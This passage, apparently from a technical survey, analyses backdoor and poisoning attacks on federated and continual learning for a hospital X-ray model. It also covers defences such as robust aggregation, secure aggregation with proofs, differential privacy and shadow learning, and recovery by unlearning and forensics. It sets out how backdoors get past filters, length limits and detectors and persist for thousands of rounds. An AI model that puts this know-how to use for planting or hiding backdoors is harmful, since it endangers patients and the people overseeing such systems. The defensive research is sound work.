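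Three malicious participants did more harm with false labels than five did. Perifanis and Pavlidis chose new attackers for each run, and the three happened to hold almost two thirds of the circles, while the five held about a fifth. With five attackers, the honest participants' circles outnumbered the falsely labelled ones. No honest participant had correctly labelled images with the trigger to counteract the backdoor, so its effect grew steadily with the number of triggered images, much as the uncontested parameter did in the earlier example.

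An operator should therefore ask how many hospitals might be dishonest and which ones hold the data for each diagnosis. If hospital D treated most of the federation's tuberculosis patients, it could corrupt only that diagnosis with 20% of the total weight.

The experimental setup also made the attack difficult. Most of the network was frozen, so the final layer could respond to the trigger only through features the model already had. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 60% even when every participant was malicious. It might have risen with more rounds, since with five attackers it went from 27.3% to 31.3% in the last ten. Each figure comes from a single run.

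### One malicious participant in a hundred

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more worrying result with a single attacker. The federation had 100 participants, and the server drew ten at random each round. The attacker could act only during the first 50 rounds, so it could expect to take part about five times. It knew neither the other participants' updates nor which defence the server used. The experiments trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, starting from a clean, already trained model.

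The table gives the attack success rate with plain averaging, measured over the ten rounds after the attack ended. Neurotoxin (2022) was an earlier attempt to make federated backdoors last, and A3FL (2023) adapts its trigger as the model changes.

| Attack | Malicious participants of 100 | Success with mildly uneven data | Success with very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
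| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.5% | |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.2% | 17.0% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 99.99% |

DOPA is designed to produce a trigger that works however the other participants train. With plain averaging, it changed accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by only 0.1 percentage points. Neurotoxin needs more attackers or more time, and Qin and colleagues report that it came close to its originally published results when they ran it for longer.

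DOPA succeeded where Perifanis and Pavlidis's backdoor failed because the trigger and the model were different. Perifanis and Pavlidis used a fixed pattern and a mostly frozen network, whereas Qin and colleagues designed their trigger for the attack and targeted a model whose features could change. The lone attacker's participation rate cannot explain the difference, because in both experiments the attacker was one of ten participants in any round it joined, and in the failed one it joined all 50. If the hospitals train only a final layer on top of a frozen network, their risk may be closer to that in Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment, though a designed trigger could still do better than a fixed one.

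In the test with very uneven data, two of the twelve defences held DOPA's success rate to 47% and 38%. The same two held it to 43% and 46% when the data were only mildly uneven. Those rates would still be unacceptable for an X-ray system.

The success rate may also overstate the effect of the poisoning. The attacker tuned the trigger on copies of the current model, so some errors might come from weaknesses the model already had. The main results do not include the trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model, the control that Nguyen and colleagues used to rule out this explanation for prompt-based learners.

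### Why uneven data can help either side

Suppose nine honest updates each have length 1. Their sum has length 9 if they all point the same way, but only $\sqrt9=3$ if they are mutually perpendicular. An attacker limited to the same length therefore has more relative influence when the honest updates are perpendicular, and several attackers who agree on a direction have even more.

Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) built an attack around this weakness in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. A coordinated group of attackers pushes the shared model towards the same backdoored version, while the honest participants' updates pull it in different directions. In their analysis, the group needs fewer attackers the more the honest participants' data differ. In their experiments, attackers making up 0.5% of participants planted a backdoor that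 succeeded more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest participants, even though the server used defensive training methods.

The same attack could look minor when its effect was averaged across all participants. Participants whose data most resembled the attackers' were at greater risk, so a malicious children's hospital might endanger other children's hospitals without the other participants noticing. This is another reason to test the model separately at each site.

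Uneven data across participants does not help every attack. Lai and colleagues also tried two older backdoor methods on text from 5,600 participants, with 0.1% or 1% malicious, and saw only modest changes as they made the data more or less even. In Qin and colleagues' tests, very uneven data cut the A3FL attack's success rate from 99.2% to 17.0% with plain averaging, but raised it from 11.2% to 70.6% under one defensive rule. An operator therefore cannot assume that a defence tested on participants with similar data will work when their data differ widely.

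### After the attacker leaves

Early federated backdoors tended to fade once the attacker stopped contributing. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to dilution by later honest updates and present an attack designed to resist it. They report that, on traffic-sign images, its success rate 120 rounds after the attack was more than 50% higher than the comparison method's.

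Qin and colleagues followed their model for much longer. The attacker stopped after round 50, yet under several defences the trigger still worked almost every time at round 2,000. Under another defence, it worked for up to 1,200 rounds. The older attacks stopped working much sooner, even with more malicious participants. The missing control matters here too, because a weakness that nobody planted could also last for thousands of rounds.

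How quickly a backdoor fades matters both while the attacker is contributing and afterwards. As a rough example, suppose a malicious hospital contributes every tenth round, and each poisoned contribution adds one unit of strength to a backdoor. If honest training leaves 90% of the strength after each round, the backdoor never exceeds about 1.5 units and is almost gone 50 rounds after the hospital leaves. If 99% remains after each round, the backdoor builds up to about 10.5 units, and more than six remain 50 rounds after the hospital leaves. A method that protects old knowledge could move a federation from the first case towards the second, as happened with the language model that Cui and colleagues trained.

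An attacker that keeps participating can also overcome a defence gradually. A filter may remove most poisoned updates in every round, but if a few get through each time, their effects can accumulate. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) call this "backdoor leakage" in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They tested existing defences on a dataset of handwritten characters in runs of 12,000 rounds, with 3% of participants malicious. The attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every defence.

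The backdoor did not show up in early tests. At one point in training, the model was 99% accurate on ordinary images and the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time. When a quarter of participants were malicious, the model learned the backdoor before its main task. A group with one dishonest hospital in five is closer to the second case.

At one round a day, 12,000 rounds would take about 33 years, so the five hospitals would probably never train for that long. But they cannot work out a safe number of rounds from these experiments, because one hospital out of five has far more weight than 3% of a large federation.

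Chen and colleagues argue that success in the final round is a poor measure of an attack, and that researchers should also report how stable the attack is over time and how much it reduces ordinary accuracy. The hospitals could add these measures to the planted-trigger test described earlier. One simulated hospital would contribute the trigger for a fixed number of rounds and then withdraw. The auditor would keep recording the attack's success rate at every remaining site until it had stayed low for many rounds. The simulated hospitals should change tasks at different times, so that the test reproduces the uneven updates of the real federation.

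## Combining federated updates that cannot be inspected

Instead of plain averaging, a server can combine updates using robust aggregation, which limits the influence of extreme ones. Most robust aggregation rules compare the hospitals' updates with one another, but secure aggregation hides individual updates to protect patients. The federation must then give up some privacy, give up some checking, or accept the overhead of cryptography that preserves part of both.

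### Limiting one extreme update

Suppose five hospitals send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −20 for one parameter, and the last hospital is malicious. The average is −3.16, so one hospital has reversed a change on which the other four agreed. Five common rules would handle the same numbers as follows:

- **Norm clipping** is the length cap described earlier. With a cap of 2, the −20 becomes −2 and the average is 0.44.
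- **The coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately, which is 1.0 here.
- **The trimmed mean** discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Without 1.2 and −20, the result is also 1.0.
- **Krum** keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues proposed it alongside their proof that weighted averages cannot tolerate an attacker. If at most $f$ of $K$ participants are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its $K-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the lowest total. Here 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, while −20 scores about 878.
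- **Comparison with trusted data** requires the server to train on a small clean collection of its own. In a method called FLTrust, the server ignores updates that point away from its own, gives more weight to those that point the same way, and rescales them all to the length of its own. If the server's update is 1.0, the result is 1.0.

Now replace the −20 with an honest 6, from a hospital whose patients have a disease that the others have never treated.

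| Rule | Result with −20 | Result with an honest 6 | When the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −3.16 | 2.04 | Every participant is honest |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.44 | 1.24 | Harmful updates are longer than honest ones |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.1 | Most participants are honest and broadly agree |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 1.1 | Attackers number no more than the values discarded at each end |
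| Krum | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0 or 1.1 | The server knows the most attackers to expect, and honest updates lie close together |
| Trusted data | 1.0 | 1.0 | The server's data resemble every honest participant's |

The median would still be 1.1 if the fifth hospital had sent 1.2 or 600, so it loses nearly all of that hospital's new knowledge. Clipping keeps more of the knowledge but also lets through more of an attack. If a malicious hospital had sent the 6 instead, the five numbers would be the same as before, so no rule that uses only those numbers could accept the honest hospital's update and reject the malicious one's.

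Detectors that use more information can make the same mistake. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) examines an earlier detector that scores each participant by how unusual its model's internal activity is. Honest participants with the most distinctive data often scored much like attackers. That detector also removes about half the participants in every round, because it rejects anyone with an above-average score. The paper's proposed replacement misclassified fewer than 1% of honest participants, but the paper tests it only on small images of digits and clothing.

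Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* that a server is unlikely to have trusted data that match the participants' data. They instead generate synthetic test data from the shared models of the first few rounds. One version of their method accepts only participants whose models have a below-median loss on these data, so it would reject three of five hospitals even if all were honest. Another version groups participants by their losses and has no fixed quota. Data generated from the early models may contain little information about a disease that appears later.

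In their usual form, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum treat every hospital equally. A hospital therefore gains nothing by exaggerating its number of images, but an honest hospital with a very large collection loses influence. Krum's guarantee against $f$ attackers also requires more than $2f+2$ participants, so a federation of five can tolerate one attacker but not two.

### How masks hide the individual updates

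Secure aggregation relies on random masks that cancel out in the sum. In the earlier federated averaging example, hospitals A, B and C had weighted updates of +0.10, −0.03 and +0.02, or 10, −3 and 2 in hundredths.

Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose hospitals A and B share 47, A and C share 15, and B and C share 62.

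| Hospital | Weighted update | Masks | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +47 + 15 | 72 |
| B | −3 | −47 + 62 | 12 |
| C | 2 | −15 − 62 | −75 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server gets a total of 9, which represents an increase of 0.09. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps round at a large number, like the hours on a clock, so each masked value looks completely random.

If C disconnects before sending its value, the server is left with 84, which still includes C's masks of 15 and 62. The protocol lets the remaining participants help reconstruct those masks. Subtracting them from 84 gives 7, the correct sum for A and B.

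The protection is weaker in a small federation. If A and B pool what they know, they can subtract their own updates from the total and recover C's.

The masks also hide the individual updates, which most robust rules need. The server can't find the median of three numbers when it knows only their sum. It also can't measure the distances between updates that Krum uses, or compare each update with one it computed itself. It could ask the hospitals to clip their updates before masking them, but a malicious hospital would not comply. Cryptographers can in principle compute a median on hidden values, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, consider the overhead of general-purpose methods too high for federated learning.

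### Proving that a hidden update is small

A cap on length is easier to enforce because the server can check each update separately. RoFL adds such a check to secure aggregation. It works in four steps:

1. Each hospital sends a cryptographic commitment to its update. This fixes the values without revealing them, much like a sealed envelope.
2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the values are within the permitted bounds and reveals nothing else about them. The bound can apply to each parameter or to the length of the whole update.
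3. The server checks the proof, rejects any update that fails and flags the hospital that sent it.
4. The server combines the commitments and checks that they match the masked sum. This stops a hospital from proving one update and submitting another.

The original masking protocol does not check that masks are consistent, so a participant using inconsistent masks could change the total to any value. RoFL guarantees a correct result only if the server follows the protocol. The hospitals also have to do more computation and send more data, because they commit to every value in the update. The size of the proofs grows only with the logarithm of the number of values.

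Two later systems develop the idea. ACORN also proves bounds on hidden updates and reduces communication. EIFFeL supports a wider range of checks, but the participants must help to verify one another's updates. It still checks each update separately, so it does not give the server the comparisons between hospitals' updates that Krum needs.

### What gets past a length limit

A proof of an update's length does not show whether the training images were poisoned. Lycklama and colleagues tested how well a length limit stops poisoning, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. One attacker took part in every round, among 30 participants for the digits and 40 for CIFAR-10. Without a limit, the attacker could make the model misread ordinary 7s as 1s more than 95% of the time, or green cars as birds more than 80% of the time. A suitable limit stopped both attacks with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

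The limit on update length has to suit the current round, because honest updates usually shrink as training progresses. A loose limit leaves room for an attack, while a tight one slows learning from honest updates. Lycklama and colleagues had good results with a limit of 1.5 times the median length that participants report. A few false reports can't shift the median far, and the researchers consider the privacy loss from revealing the lengths small.

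Attacks on rare inputs were harder to stop. One targeted 7s written with a crossbar, and another photographs of one airline's planes. Under the same kind of limit, the first reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds and the second after 500, while attacks on ordinary images stayed below 10% throughout. Honest participants have too few of these rare images to correct the model, and adding an artificial trigger to an ordinary image makes it rare in the same way. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a limit tight enough to stop these attacks would also prevent the model from learning honest but unusual cases.

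They still consider the limits useful, because an attacker in a large phone network is unlikely to be chosen round after round. That reasoning does not apply to five hospitals that all join every round. In the digit experiment, the limit worked well when up to about 7% of participants were malicious, but at 27% even the attack on ordinary 7s succeeded more than half the time.

### Checking groups or trusting the hardware

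The server could also divide the participants into groups, use secure aggregation within each group and compare the group averages. Suppose ten hospitals form five pairs, nine honest hospitals send 1, and the tenth sends −20. Four pairs average 1 and the fifth averages −9.5. The median of the five averages is still 1, but the honest hospital paired with the attacker loses its contribution.

If ten hospitals are grouped into five pairs, three attackers in different pairs would control most of the pairs despite being only 30% of the hospitals. If the server publishes a pair's sum, each partner can also subtract its own update to find the other's. Larger groups give more privacy but leave fewer averages to compare. Five hospitals could form only a pair and a trio, so the server could not use a majority to decide which group's average was wrong.

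Robust Federated Aggregation (RFA) approximates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, by repeating a weighted average several times, without fixed groups. The server needs only sums, so it can still use secure aggregation. But each round of training requires several rounds of aggregation, and participants must calculate their weights honestly.

Trusted hardware can enforce that kind of honesty. Some processors have an isolated area, called an enclave, that can prove which program it ran. An enclave at each hospital could show that the hospital used the agreed training program. Wang and colleagues, who described backdoor leakage, suggest this approach, but the attackers they consider can still supply any data. If hospital D blurs its pneumonia images before they enter the enclave, the proof will still be valid.

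An enclave on the server could instead open the hidden updates and run Krum or the median without showing them to the operator. The hospitals would then have to trust the enclave's manufacturer and accept the risk of leaks, since researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves. They would also still face the problem of the honest 6.

Few ready-made systems offer these options together. Of the 14 federated platforms that Chen and colleagues list, seven support secure aggregation and one supports trusted hardware. Two of the seven, IBM FL and Flower, also list Krum. The two features may not work at the same time, since Krum needs the distances between updates, which secure aggregation hides.

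### Adding noise to limit one hospital's influence

Differential privacy limits how much one participant can change the outcome of training. The server clips every update and adds random noise to the sum. The guarantee states that, for any set of possible trained models,

$$P(\text{with the participant}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{without the participant}) + \delta .$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The bound also applies to poisoning. Suppose the model would have some harmful behaviour 1% of the time without hospital D. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, D can raise that to at most 2.7%. With $\varepsilon=5$, the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

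Every round adds to the total $\varepsilon$, which is a particular difficulty for a model that never stops learning. By the simplest accounting, a federation that adds 0.1 per round reaches 5 after 50 rounds, though more careful accounting gives a lower figure. Hassanpour, Moradikia and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy Preservation in Robust Continual Learning*, propose a method that aims to continue training without using up the privacy allowance while also reducing forgetting. They acknowledge that the noise makes the model less useful.

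The loss of accuracy is much worse with few participants. Suppose the server clips each update to length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter in the sum. With five hospitals, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 per parameter. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector then has a length of about 200, while the average update has a length of at most 1. With 10,000 phones, the noise vector would have a length of about 0.1.

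Clipping and noise reduce the model's accuracy more for patients with unusual conditions. In the one-parameter example, clipping the honest update of 6 to 2 cuts its contribution to the average from 1.2 to 0.4, before the server adds any noise. The privacy guarantee requires a loss of this kind, because the trained model must look much the same whether or not that hospital takes part. If only hospital D treats tuberculosis patients, a strong hospital-level guarantee would stop the model from learning much about tuberculosis.

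Hospitals can instead protect individual patients by adding noise during their own training. This reduces accuracy less, but it limits the influence of each record, not of a whole hospital. A malicious hospital can skip the noise or alter thousands of records together.

Some defences use clipping with much weaker noise and give no meaningful guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested one such defence with 15% of participants malicious, and the final attack success rate was 100% on handwritten characters and 91% on CIFAR-10.

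### A second model that starts afresh

Wang and colleagues say their 2022 method, shadow learning, was the first to protect continuously trained federated models from backdoors. Because filters gradually fail, the method keeps two models. The main model trains on everyone's updates, including poisoned ones. The shadow model trains only on updates that pass a filter, and it stops early, before the remaining poison has much effect. When the data change enough, the server discards the shadow model and starts a new one.

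Suppose the main model is suspected of having a backdoor that makes it report healthy lungs. The server accepts the main model's answer if it is "pneumonia", but if it is "healthy", the server passes the image to the shadow model and uses the shadow model's answer instead.

The table gives attack success rates after long training. In each case, the comparison is with the best of nine other defences. These include RFA and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates.

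| Data | Malicious participants | Shadow learning | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 15% | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 45% | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 18.7% | 88.9% |

These participants all had similar data. When Wang and colleagues divided the characters unevenly, the attack's success rate ranged from 3.1% to 11.1% with a filter that used each participant's average internal features for the suspected class. The rate was between 57% and 74% when participants sent one average for all classes combined. The lower rate therefore required participants to reveal more about their data, in addition to their individual updates.

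Under simplified conditions, the filter can provably reduce a poisoned share of $\alpha$ to about $\alpha^3$, up to a constant factor, if poisoned and clean features are far enough apart. But the proof requires the number of participants to grow at least as fast as $d^2/\alpha^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and 20% of participants malicious, that expression is 12,500, so the proof does not cover a federation of five.

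Wang and colleagues also tested shadow learning on changing data by cutting the number of images in four of the character classes to a tenth midway through training. With 15% of participants malicious, accuracy stayed at 99.7% and attack success at 1.0%. The hospitals would face a harder change, because a new disease adds something the model has never learned. Wang and colleagues also distinguish their goal from continual learning, since they aim only for good performance on the current data.

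### Cleaning the combined model

*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) combines three defences. The server divides the updates into two clusters and treats one as suspicious. It also keeps a penalty score for each participant, which it raises when the participant's update is in the suspicious cluster and lowers otherwise. Finally, it trains a clean copy of the shared model to reproduce the average outputs of the accepted models on synthetic images. The generator that makes these images needs a small set of clean images to start.

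The main experiment on CIFAR-10 had 50 participants, a fifth of them malicious, and half took part in each round. The attackers altered only a small part of their data. The results for unevenly divided data come from the most uneven division tested.

| Defence | Accuracy, similar data | Attack success, similar data | Accuracy, uneven data | Attack success, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 85.5% | 86.3% | 94.7% |
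| Median | 87.5% | 95.3% | 86.3% | 97.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.0% | 86.0% | 82.7% | 97.8% |
| FLTrust | 87.9% | 90.4% | 86.4% | 99.2% |
| FLAME | 84.9% | 88.7% | 59.4% | 0.4% |
| DROP | 76.1% | 1.3% | 69.3% | 88.7% |

With similar data, none of the four older defences reduced the attack's success. The poisoned updates stayed close to the honest ones, which made them hard to detect with rules that look for outliers. DROP stopped the attack but reduced accuracy by more than 11 points, and the loss was as large with no attacker present.

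Uneven data removed most of DROP's protection. FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and noise, blocked the attack in that setting, but the model's accuracy fell to 59.4%. At a milder level of unevenness, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, so a low attack success rate there would be little evidence of a useful defense.

The results also depended on the task and the number of attackers. In one test of Multi-Krum on handwritten characters, attack success was 1% when 20% of participants were malicious, but 99% when 40% were. When the data were uneven, DROP did much better on these characters than on CIFAR-10, and attack success on the characters was 16.5% in the most uneven case.

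Syros and colleagues also varied ordinary training settings, such as how long each participant trains between rounds. On CIFAR-10 with similar data, attack success under DROP stayed at or below 5.5% across ten such configurations, but the model's accuracy ranged from 63% to 81%. An operator who changes the training schedule therefore needs to retest the defence.

If an honest hospital's images showed a new disease, its updates could repeatedly fall in the suspicious cluster. Its penalty score would then keep rising, and the server could exclude it permanently. Hospitals would need a way to appeal, with an independent examination of the images.

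### Keeping the final layers at each hospital

A simpler defence is to share only part of the model. *FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has participants share the layers that extract features from an image but keep the final layers, which turn those features into a label, private. The idea came from an experiment with digits in which the researchers combined parts of a clean model and a backdoored one. The backdoor worked if and only if the final layers came from the backdoored model.

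They then tested 100 participants, 90 of them malicious, and measured results on the honest participants' models. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary trigger succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 35% under plain averaging. Accuracy was 76%, compared with 65% under plain averaging and 79% without an attack. But a backdoor attack on rare images still succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 84% under plain averaging. Lycklama and colleagues found the same kind of weakness with length limits.

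The choice of which layers to share affects how often backdoors succeed. In another CIFAR-10 test, sharing one more layer raised the backdoor success rate from 10.9% to 36.9% but barely changed ordinary accuracy.

FL-PLAS could let the five hospitals hide their individual updates with secure aggregation, because the server only averages the shared layers. But the federation would end up with five models instead of one. If hospital A has never labelled tuberculosis, its final layers can't diagnose it, however much hospital D has improved the shared features. A new hospital would also need enough labelled images to train its own final layers.

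### Defences that have faced changing tasks

There is much less evidence on changing tasks. The shadow learning experiments used shifting data but did not measure whether the method retained old tasks. Ma and colleagues tested their Safe-FCL defence on four successive language tasks, as described earlier. The DROP and FL-PLAS results above come from fixed data sets.

The March 2026 study by Chen and colleagues does not fill this gap, because they ran it with every robust defence switched off. They did find that, under their more practical conditions, an attack on rare inputs remained consistently effective on a collection of hospital discharge records, while three other attacks were much weaker.

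Chen and colleagues warn against calling a defence practical if it was tested against artificially strong attacks. They also advise checking how stable an attack is over time, which matters for defences too. In the DROP experiments, FLAME and FLIP (a defence in which participants train against reconstructed triggers) sometimes suppressed the attack in one round and let it return in another.

Before choosing a rule, the hospitals can extend the planted-trigger test described earlier by adding a simulated honest hospital that introduces a new diagnosis. They would then also measure the model's accuracy on that diagnosis under each rule. A rule that blocks the trigger but prevents the model from learning the new diagnosis would be unsuitable for continual learning.

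## Undoing a poisoned contribution and keeping the records to do so

Suppose the hospitals' group has grown to twelve members, and each has delivered one task to a central learner. After the twelfth task, the operator learns that hospital D, which supplied the fourth task, was malicious. The operator has deleted everyone's images, as agreed. The repairs it can make depend on what else it saved and whether the other hospitals will help.

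### Four ways back from task 12

Rollback restores the parameters saved before the suspect contribution. Restoring the model saved after task 3 removes D's contribution, but also discards what the model learned from eight honest hospitals in tasks 5 to 12.

In the earlier one-parameter EWC example, the poisoned task moves the parameter from 0 to −2, and each honest task then closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 1.

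| What the operator does after task 12 | Parameter |
|---|---|
| Keeps the poisoned model | 0.50 |
| Rolls back to task 3 | 0 |
| Rolls back, then retrains on tasks 5 to 12 | 0.83 |
| Subtracts the change that D's task made | 2.50 |

Rollback alone leaves the parameter further from 1 than the poison did. If D only lowered general accuracy, the operator might do better to keep the damaged model until it can arrange retraining. Keeping it is unsafe if D introduced a backdoor, however good the model's average accuracy, because the model reports healthy lungs whenever the trigger appears and training on honest data may never weaken that behavior.

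In the last row, the operator adds 2 back to the parameter to cancel the −2 shift from D's task. This overshoots because the eight later tasks have already repaired all but about 0.34 of that shift. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, describe the same problem in federations. Each later round starts from a model that contains the target's contribution, so everyone's later updates depend on it.

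Retraining gives the best result in the table, but it requires all eight hospitals to still have their images and be allowed to share them. If three have deleted theirs, the operator must either retrain a clean model without those images or keep the poisoned model to retain what it learned from them.

Approximate removal, often called unlearning, adjusts the current model until it resembles one that never trained on D's data. It needs less help from the other hospitals but gives weaker assurance that the data's influence is gone. If the operator had used a separate module for each hospital from the start, as in FlexOlmo, it could delete D's module and keep the other eleven.

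### Rebuilding a federated model from stored updates

Federated participants keep their own data, so they can retrain without sending images anywhere, but they would have to repeat hundreds or thousands of rounds. Several methods reduce that work by storing old updates on the server and reusing them.

FedEraser, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, stores every participant's update at regular intervals. To remove D, the server starts again from the initial model. At each stored round, the remaining participants train briefly from the rebuilt model, which shows the direction in which it should now move. The server keeps that direction but takes the distance from the stored update:

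$$\text{new update} = \lVert \text{stored update} \rVert \times \frac{\text{brief update}}{\lVert \text{brief update} \rVert}.$$

If the stored update has length 0.5 and the update from the brief training points along (0.6, 0.8), the server uses (0.3, 0.4). Storing updates from every second round and halving the local training makes FedEraser about four times faster than retraining. Adding up the stored updates without this correction takes almost no time, but on CIFAR-10 it produced a model with 40.8% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for FedEraser.

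Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, ask even less of the participants. Their server stores the shared model and every update from every round, then estimates what each honest participant would have sent if D had never taken part. The updates here are slopes of the participants' losses, and the estimate is

$$\hat g = \bar g + \tilde H\,(\hat w - \bar w).$$

The participant reported slope $\bar g$ at the poisoned model $\bar w$. The rebuilt model is at $\hat w$, and $\tilde H$ estimates how quickly the slope changes between them. Suppose a hospital's loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, so its slope is $w-1$. It reported −3 when the poisoned model was at −2. If the rebuilt model is at 0 and the server estimates $\tilde H$ as 1, it calculates $-3 + 1\times 2 = -1$, which is the true slope. If it had estimated $\tilde H$ as 0.8, it would have calculated −1.4.

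Such errors accumulate over many rounds, so participants still compute some real updates. In the main tests, they did so in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looked abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule requires 222 real updates per participant, 89% fewer than computing one every round.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Crab that stores less. It keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, within those rounds, the 70% of updates closest in direction to the combined update. It returns to the latest stored model on which the malicious participants had little measured influence, rather than to the initial model.

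The storage column below is a rough estimate for twelve hospitals, 1,000 rounds and a model with 86 million parameters at four bytes each. The results come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Estimated storage | Result in its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| FedEraser | 2.1 TB | Accuracy within 0.6 points of retraining on average, in about a quarter of the time |
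| FedRecover | 4.5 TB | Backdoor success on handwritten digits cut from 100% to 1%, the same as retraining, with 40 of 100 participants malicious |
| Crab | 1.9 TB | Accuracy on handwritten digits restored from 46.7% to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining, with half of 20 participants malicious |

A dozen hospitals could store any of these. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million participants joining 100 rounds each would need about 100 TB of storage, even with a very small model. For a central learner, one checkpoint after each of the twelve tasks would take only about 4 GB.

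### What the recovery methods assume

All three methods need to know which contributors were malicious. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with imperfect lists of attackers and found that it still matched retraining in most cases. Under plain averaging, however, its results diverged from retraining when the list missed 40% or more of the attackers. This tolerance for missed attackers doesn't help a group of twelve hospitals with one attacker, because a list that omits that hospital misses all the attackers.

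The honest participants must also still be available to recompute their updates. When Cao and colleagues rebuilt models from stored updates alone, the models performed close to random guessing. Availability is especially hard to ensure in continual learning, because a hospital may have left after its task or deleted last year's images. None of the three papers tests a sequence of changing tasks, so they address an easier problem than the one the operator faces at task 12.

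Crab selects updates by direction, which could also hurt unusual hospitals. An honest children's hospital whose updates point away from the majority's would often be missing from the stored history, so a model rebuilt from that history would probably reflect its patients less well. A malicious update could be left out for the same reason, since a backdoor update may point in a different direction from the others. Jiang and colleagues treat an attacker with no stored updates as having had negligible influence, but such an attacker could still have affected the model.

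The word "certified" in the paper's title refers to a mathematical limit on the distance between Crab's parameters and those of a retrained model. The limit grows with the number of rounds, and its proof assumes smooth losses, bounded slopes, and a retrained model that starts from the same rollback point as Crab. If that point already contained a backdoor, both models could keep it and still satisfy the limit. The experiments are more reassuring, since backdoor success fell to around 10%, roughly the share of test images that really belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

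FedRecover's guarantee has similar limits. It holds only if the server has identified every attacker and the loss is shaped like a single smooth bowl, which isn't the case for neural networks.

Recovery from stored updates also conflicts with secure aggregation, because a server that receives only sums has no individual updates to reuse. The federation can still roll back and retrain.

### Whether unlearning removes poison

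Some removal methods depend on the participant that is leaving. Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning* (which shares its title with the FedEraser paper), have that participant reverse its own training. The participant changes the model to increase the loss on its own data, while keeping the model close to a reference built from the others' parameters. The remaining participants then repair the result in a few ordinary rounds. This suits an honest hospital that wants to withdraw, but it would be a poor way to remove D because it asks a known attacker to send one more set of parameters.

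Many tests of unlearning also measure privacy instead of safety. Liu and colleagues checked whether an outsider could tell which records had trained the model, using a score that reaches 1 when every guess is right. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.95 before removal to 0.63 after it, about the same as for a retrained model. This is good evidence that the model had forgotten individual records, but it provides little evidence about backdoors, which the experiments did not include.

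In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, released in 2024 and presented at a conference in 2025, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues applied several approximate unlearning methods to poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the poison's effects across several types of attack, even when allowed a lot of computation, and offered little advantage over retraining. The hospitals' operator would be in a worse position, because many of these methods use the poisoned images, which it no longer has.

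Fine-tuning on clean data is another common suggestion. In Cao and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and its error rate was much higher when the mix of digits in those examples differed from the mix in the original training data. The hospitals' operator has no such collection of clean X-rays.

An operator that repairs a poisoned model without fully retraining it should test the repaired model for the original fault. If the operator knows the trigger, it can measure the attack success rate before and after the repair. If not, it can plant its own trigger in an isolated copy of the model and rehearse the repair there.

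### Tracing a fault to a hospital

So far the operator has known that D was responsible. More often, someone will notice a strange diagnosis and not know what caused it.

A central learner that saved a checkpoint after each of the twelve tasks can run the misread X-ray through every checkpoint. If those up to task 3 classify it correctly and every later one classifies it as healthy, task 4 is the most likely source of the poison. This test takes little compute, but the first bad checkpoint may follow a clean contribution, because the attack on generative replay described earlier does its damage only after the learner moves on to another task.

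In a federation, all the hospitals contribute to every checkpoint, and the server needs their individual updates. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed FLForensics for this case. The server saves the shared model and all the updates in some rounds. When someone reports an image $x$ that the model assigns to the wrong class $y$, the server gives each participant $i$ a score:

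$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)\cdot g_t^i .$$

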